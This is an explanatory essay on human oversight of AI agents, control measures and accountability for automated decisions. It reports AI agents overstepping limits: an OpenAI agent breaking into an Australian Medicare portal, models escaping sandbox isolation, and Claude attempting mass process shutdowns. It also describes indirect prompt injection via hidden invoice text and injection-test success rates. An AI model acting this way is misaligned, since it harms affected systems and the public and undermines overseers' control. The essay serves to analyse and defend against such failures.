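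In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a document, email or web page that the agent will read. For example, a fraudster might add a line of white text to a PDF invoice, telling the agent that the supplier has a new account number. The clerk's approval screen doesn't show that line. It shows a payment to a familiar supplier for a plausible amount, so he will notice the fraud only if he compares the account number with the one on file.

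Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try such attacks on several AI models. The testers wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, checks switched off | 0.09% on average |
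| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, so auto mode added little protection. For the OpenAI model, automatic review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and the new version may have affected them.

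With no successes in 720 attempts, the risk could still be as high as about 0.4%, using the rule of dividing three by the number of tests. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. Dividing by 72 may be fairer, which raises the limit to about 4%. The test also had no human approvers, so it can't show whether people would have noticed the attacks that worked.

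Human approval is most likely to work against an agent that is mistaken, because nobody is trying to make the request look harmless. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which cloud software runs, and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. An engineer who knew that those jobs were still running would very likely have refused too, provided the prompt showed what the command would affect. If it had shown only a line of code, the engineer would have had to work that out.

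### Limits that don't depend on attention

A reviewer reduces risk by catching harmful actions. A company can also make such actions impossible or limit their cost. For example, the €20,000 daily cap on the invoice agent keeps any single harmful payment below €25,000, the amount at which a careful reviewer breaks even when one payment in 10,000 is harmful. A person therefore no longer has to look at every payment, and the cap's reliability doesn't depend on how alert a reviewer is.

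The most general limit of this kind is least privilege, which means that an agent gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders but doesn't need to edit them. If it can't edit them, neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction can make it change an order to match a false invoice. Someone has to work out what access each agent needs and repeat this when the task changes. This work is tedious, so companies are tempted to grant broad access and rely on approvals instead.

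Separate credentials divide a job so that no single agent can complete a fraud. The manufacturer could let one agent read suppliers' emails but give it no access to the bank. A second program, which never reads emails, would send payments only to accounts already on file. A hidden instruction in an email could still confuse the first agent, but it couldn't redirect the money.

An isolated environment, often called a sandbox, is a closed copy of a system in which an agent can work without touching the real one. It works well for programming, where an agent can break the copy without consequences, but not for payments, because the money eventually has to leave. Isolation can also fail. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports that OpenAI's models got past the isolation controls in security tests and reached the internet. An agent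 that escapes with no passwords can do less damage than one that has the company's bank login, so it makes sense to combine several of these limits.

Delays help with actions that nobody can undo. The manufacturer could hold the first payment to any new bank account for three days, so the clerk wouldn't have to spot a fraud at the moment he approves the payment. In the meantime, the real supplier might call back, or a second false request might arrive and expose the fraud. But the delay can prevent the loss only if someone checks the payment during those three days.

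Irreversible actions are rare enough for people to review them carefully. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic found, the manufacturer's 50 agents would produce about eight an hour. Checking each for two minutes would take 16 minutes of each hour, about a quarter of one person's time, while checking a tenth of all actions at the same pace would take 3.3 people. Even at ten minutes per irreversible action, the company would need fewer than two reviewers.

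Shadman Zafar, who runs the investment firm Vibrant Capital, favours fixed limits over case-by-case review. At a conference covered by TechTarget, he called human-in-the-loop the "comfort food" of AI governance and said companies choose it to avoid the hard work of designing a proper system. He would let AI write the code while people set the boundaries and verify them. He is right that approval gates are often a substitute for design. But fixed limits can't distinguish a real invoice for €1,900 from a false one, so they reduce the size of losses without preventing them all.

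### Treating the model as a possible insider

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a similar argument about AI models in "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. In security work, an insider risk is a person with legitimate access who might cause harm. In a passage quoted in Financial Express' *Insider risks*, Nadella argued that companies should design their controls on the assumption that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He didn't claim that models are malicious.

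His central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". For instance, a model could recommend a payment but not approve or make it. The company decides what the model can reach and do, and enforces those limits with controls outside the model, so they don't depend on the model following its safety instructions.

NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists seven principles from the essay. Several match limits already described, such as a ban on models granting themselves permissions. Others say that every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter, and that the model shouldn't control the evidence others use to assess it. Nadella also wants companies to test whole systems for failures and attacks, and to tell the people affected promptly when something goes wrong.

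Another principle is that a different model or an independent mechanism should help verify high-impact actions. Nadella accepts that this can't remove every risk. Experiments by Hossain and colleagues suggest that a second leading model adds rather little, so an independent mechanism, such as a phone call to the supplier, is usually better.

The best-known part of the essay is the "emergency brake". In *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, Mijares Torres (2026) reports that Nadella wants companies to make sure someone with the right authority can stop a model at any point in its work. A brake helps only after someone notices a problem. If the invoice agent makes 100 payments an hour and the clerk takes 15 minutes to react, the agent will already have made 25 payments. At up to €2,000 each, those payments could total €50,000 without the daily cap. The brake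 is therefore most useful when other limits keep the early losses small.

Comparing AI agents with insiders is useful because companies already know how to limit what one employee can do alone. Banks, for example, have long required two signatures for large payments. But the comparison makes agents look easier to manage than they are. Fear of losing their job or going to prison deters most employees from stealing, and agents have no obvious equivalent. Fifty agents running on one model might also all make the same mistake at once, which 50 employees are unlikely to do. Both differences are reasons to set tighter limits for an agent than for a clerk who does the same work.

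Nadella's essay gives principles but no measurements of how well they work. Microsoft sells AI models and computing infrastructure to companies, so it could gain if customers spend more on controls. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of it is standard security practice.

Microsoft is also trying to influence how the models themselves behave. On 14 September 2026 its AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes the requirements for human control. A model must:

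- accept any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut it down;
- stay within the task that people have authorised, and stop when the authorisation expires;
- use only the access it needs, and never try to get more;
- leave its actions visible to human auditors.

Companies can adjust much of the behaviour of the models they use, but they can't switch off these requirements. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. This is meant to prevent a common accident, in which an agent pursues a legitimate goal by means nobody approved. But a model that gives up more often will leave more work for people. Microsoft accepts that it may have to sacrifice some capability or autonomy to keep humans in control.

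In the break-even rule, training on the code makes harmful actions rarer if it succeeds, while the controls in Nadella's essay are meant to keep the loss small even if that training fails. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that written goals can't guarantee how a model will behave in new situations. The company hadn't trained any model on the draft before publishing it. It planned to revise the text after six weeks of public comment and use it to guide the development of models from 2027, so for now a customer can't rely on the code in place of a payment cap.

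## Who answers when an approved decision goes wrong?

If the manufacturer's hiring software made fewer mistakes than its recruiters, the company would have little reason under the break-even rule to pay anyone to check the scores. But the software would still wrongly reject some applicants. They might want an explanation, a chance to point out what the software had missed and be reconsidered, or someone to sue if the company had broken the law.

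When an organisation makes decisions about people, someone has to be able to give reasons, hear appeals, correct mistakes and bear responsibility. Software can draft explanations and sort appeals, but it can't pay damages or be dismissed, and it can reverse a decision only if someone has given it the authority. This argument for human-led governance holds whether or not human reviewers catch errors.

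*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two concerns behind this argument. People often aren't told about an automated decision that affects them, or have no real way to inspect and contest it. Some decisions also depend on circumstances no rule anticipated. An applicant may have a three-year gap in her CV because she was caring for a parent, and only someone with discretion can decide that the gap shouldn't count against her.

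Most of this work comes after the decision. A recruiter who spends an hour on one applicant's appeal probably does more for accountability than one who spends five seconds approving each of 5,000 scores. The argument therefore supports named owners and a working appeals process more strongly than it supports approval gates.

### How a human check can protect a bad system

Green shares these concerns but thinks human oversight is the wrong remedy. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidance, that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They miss errors and also overrule software for bad reasons. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

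He also objects that requiring a person to make the final decision weakens accountability. The requirement reassures the public, so an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. If the software then does harm, the agency's leaders can blame the employee who used it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the scores can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they can, the judge's discretion doesn't make them any more accurate.

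He also describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called their investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had put the system into use.

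The officers were at fault too, since they could have checked where Williams had been. But disciplining them left the rules unchanged. The city answered for the arrest only after Williams sued. In 2024, four years after the arrest, it agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop its police from arresting anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

Green's objection would hold even if reviewers were perfect. Suppose the manufacturer bought software that predicted which applicants would join a trade union. A careful recruiter could correct every wrong prediction, but this would make the company's discrimination more accurate. The company should not use the software at all, and a diligent reviewer might make that harder to see.

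### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

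Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it and had kept the reactor running. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and driver supervision, but only she got a criminal record.

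These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often operators take the blame for failures that others caused. They do suggest asking whether an operator had real control, or only the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe, before blaming him. If the clerk approves a false invoice for €6,000 and his screen didn't show him the purchase order, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the screen. If he had the order, the time and the authority, and didn't look, he deserves more of the blame.

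General-purpose AI makes it harder to divide the blame. Relins and Birks point out that with a narrow tool, an organisation can say exactly what the software contributed and who chose to act on it. When an AI writes an analysis and an officer edits it, nobody may be able to tell which judgments are hers. She is responsible by default because she signs the report.

### Moving responsibility up

One reply to Elish is to make the organisation liable and name a senior owner who answers for the reviewers' work. The manufacturer's finance director already has this role, but it works only if she can refuse to launch the agent. If the board overrules her and keeps her name on the form, she takes the blame in the clerk's place for a launch she couldn't stop.

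Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

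The role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

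Matching invoices to orders belongs in the bottom left once the agent has passed its tests, and Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. Hiring belongs on the right, and he would have people make those decisions by default, no matter how accurate the software is.

Green suggests gathering the evidence through laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people because they are quick to recruit, and then with the professionals who will use the system. After launch, the agency would keep recording when staff overrule the algorithm and check those decisions for racial disparities.

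A company has no voters to ask, but it can adopt the rest. The manufacturer could run its test with planted invoices before the agent goes live and let the risk manager block the launch if the clerk catches too few of them. It should repeat the test once the clerk is used to the agent, as Spatola recommends.

One drawback of this reply is that experiments take months, and people have to put up with the old process's mistakes in the meantime. It also doesn't settle who is responsible when a system passes its tests and still does harm.

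### Who made the decision? Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Derek Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them turned him down. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

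The parties disagree about the role humans played. Mobley alleges that an applicant could advance only by getting past the algorithms, while Workday says that recruiters and managers at each employer made the decisions. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show which software rejected it. The rejection might have come from a simple rule the employer set, such as a required qualification.

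Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. She reasoned that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. Fox, Chambers and Hackerott (2024), in the employment law newsletter *OFCCP Week In Review*, point out that she drew no distinction between the actions of AI and those of a human. If she had, a company could have avoided liability by replacing a human recruiting agent with a program.

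At that stage, the judge had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true, so she did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. She dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let the claim that its tools put some groups at a disadvantage proceed.

In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim.

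On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for further group claims that could cover millions of applicants. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says that 112 of the employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, but applicants to both groups reported the same outcomes.

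That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the outcomes were rejection or silence, which most applicants get from most employers, with or without AI. A useful comparison would measure how often each group of employers rejected older applicants, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age.

The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, those who joined could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), but few people would pay for a lawyer to contest a single rejected application. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

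The case closely matches Green's worry, because the vendor sells software that helps select people and, when someone objects, points to the human at the end of the process. But the court hasn't accepted that as a complete defence, and the 2024 ruling lets applicants pursue a company that has real control over the software, rather than an individual recruiter.

The dispute over who was scored also matters to the manufacturer, which should record whether software scored each applicant, what the score was and who made the decision. Without those records, it can't give a rejected applicant a reason or defend itself in court. Applicants also need to know that they were scored. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French wire report, says that experts attribute the small number of such lawsuits partly to applicants not knowing that employers use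 AI.

### Health insurers and the limits of appeals

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. The doctors then signed off the refusals of claims that didn't match, in batches.

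Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine claims. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. But patients could still have to pay the bill. Some of them sued, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed but did not decide whether the reviews were lawful.

ProPublica's account matches Green's description almost exactly. A qualified, named person approved every refusal, so a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. The doctors weren't powerless in the way the operators at Three Mile Island were, but someone above them had designed a process that let a doctor refuse dozens of claims at once.

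UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long older patients will need nursing care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and families and isn't used to decide what the insurer covers. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

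According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of those refused appealed. The 90% isn't the software's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If both figures are right and the insurer refuses 10,000 patients, 20 appeal and 18 win. If only one in ten of the other refusals is wrong, almost 1,000 people wrongly lose their care and nobody reviews their cases again.

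This is a serious problem for the idea that accountability can wait until after the decision. An appeals process helps people who are well enough, informed enough and persistent enough to use it, and someone recovering from a stroke may be none of these. An organisation that relies on appeals should therefore also recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested, and reopen the rest if many in the sample are wrong.

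### When the company pays

Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for a wrong answer. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and no employee had checked the chatbot's answer. When Moffatt complained, an employee acknowledged that the answer was misleading, but the airline still refused the refund.

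Air Canada argued, in effect, to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a person or a program had written it. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

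Moffatt did reach a human, but whoever hears a complaint also needs the authority to put it right. Letting customer service staff settle small claims like this would usually cost a company less than a hearing.

The consultancy Deloitte also had to answer for AI-generated text, in a report on Australia's welfare compliance system. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report. A university researcher noticed that it cited nonexistent academic work and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff and the department that published the report had both missed these errors. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed and published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model.

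In both cases the customer had a claim against the company and didn't have to find out which employee had failed to check. Company liability of this kind is the strongest practical answer to Elish. A firm can still blame a junior employee internally, but liability gives it a reason to fix the process. That incentive is weak when the sums are small relative to the company's size, as they were in both cases.

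### The Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent broke into

In June 2026 there was no reviewer to blame. OpenAI had set an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

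| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that the government agency uses for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff see the email |
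| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. The Australian government called the impact relatively minor. Much of the anger was over the delay, because OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in the government, 29 of them after its own security team had recorded the incident.

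OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That might justify delaying a full account, but hardly a first warning. The government was also at fault. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government systems failed to detect the break-in, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine that failure too. The warning then sat unread in an inbox for a day and a half.

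Nobody has faced a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police said they hadn't opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences. The Australian public therefore bears the cost of the investigation and repairs.

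In November, though, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to introduce mandatory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It wants to pass AI safety legislation in 2027. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make it less tempting to keep quiet.

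The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm of this kind. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. Prosecutors in bribery cases don't have to prove that a director knew about the bribe, and the company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar law for AI would make the company answerable even when no person approved the agent's action. It would also give the company a strong reason to test its controls in advance, much as Green proposes. How well the law works would depend on which procedures the courts accept as adequate. If a policy document and a reviewer's signature were enough, Green's objection would apply to the new law too.

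### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have restored a human role without a court order. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always choose to speak to a person.

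Klarna kept the AI assistant and had the new staff take over when a customer isn't satisfied, rather than approve the assistant's answers. Their role is close to the one people have in the accountability argument. The earlier arrangement gave customers worse service, and Klarna had to pay to hire again.

Amazon reportedly restored human review at an earlier stage. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after several outages at its online store, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon disputed how far AI had contributed to the outages.

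A senior engineer may well notice that a change would break a system that the junior engineer didn't know about and the AI had no information on. Seniority also makes it more plausible to hold the approver responsible. But that is fair only if the company limits how many changes the senior engineer has to approve. Otherwise they will have to approve most changes without reviewing them properly, and will be the obvious person to blame when one causes an outage.
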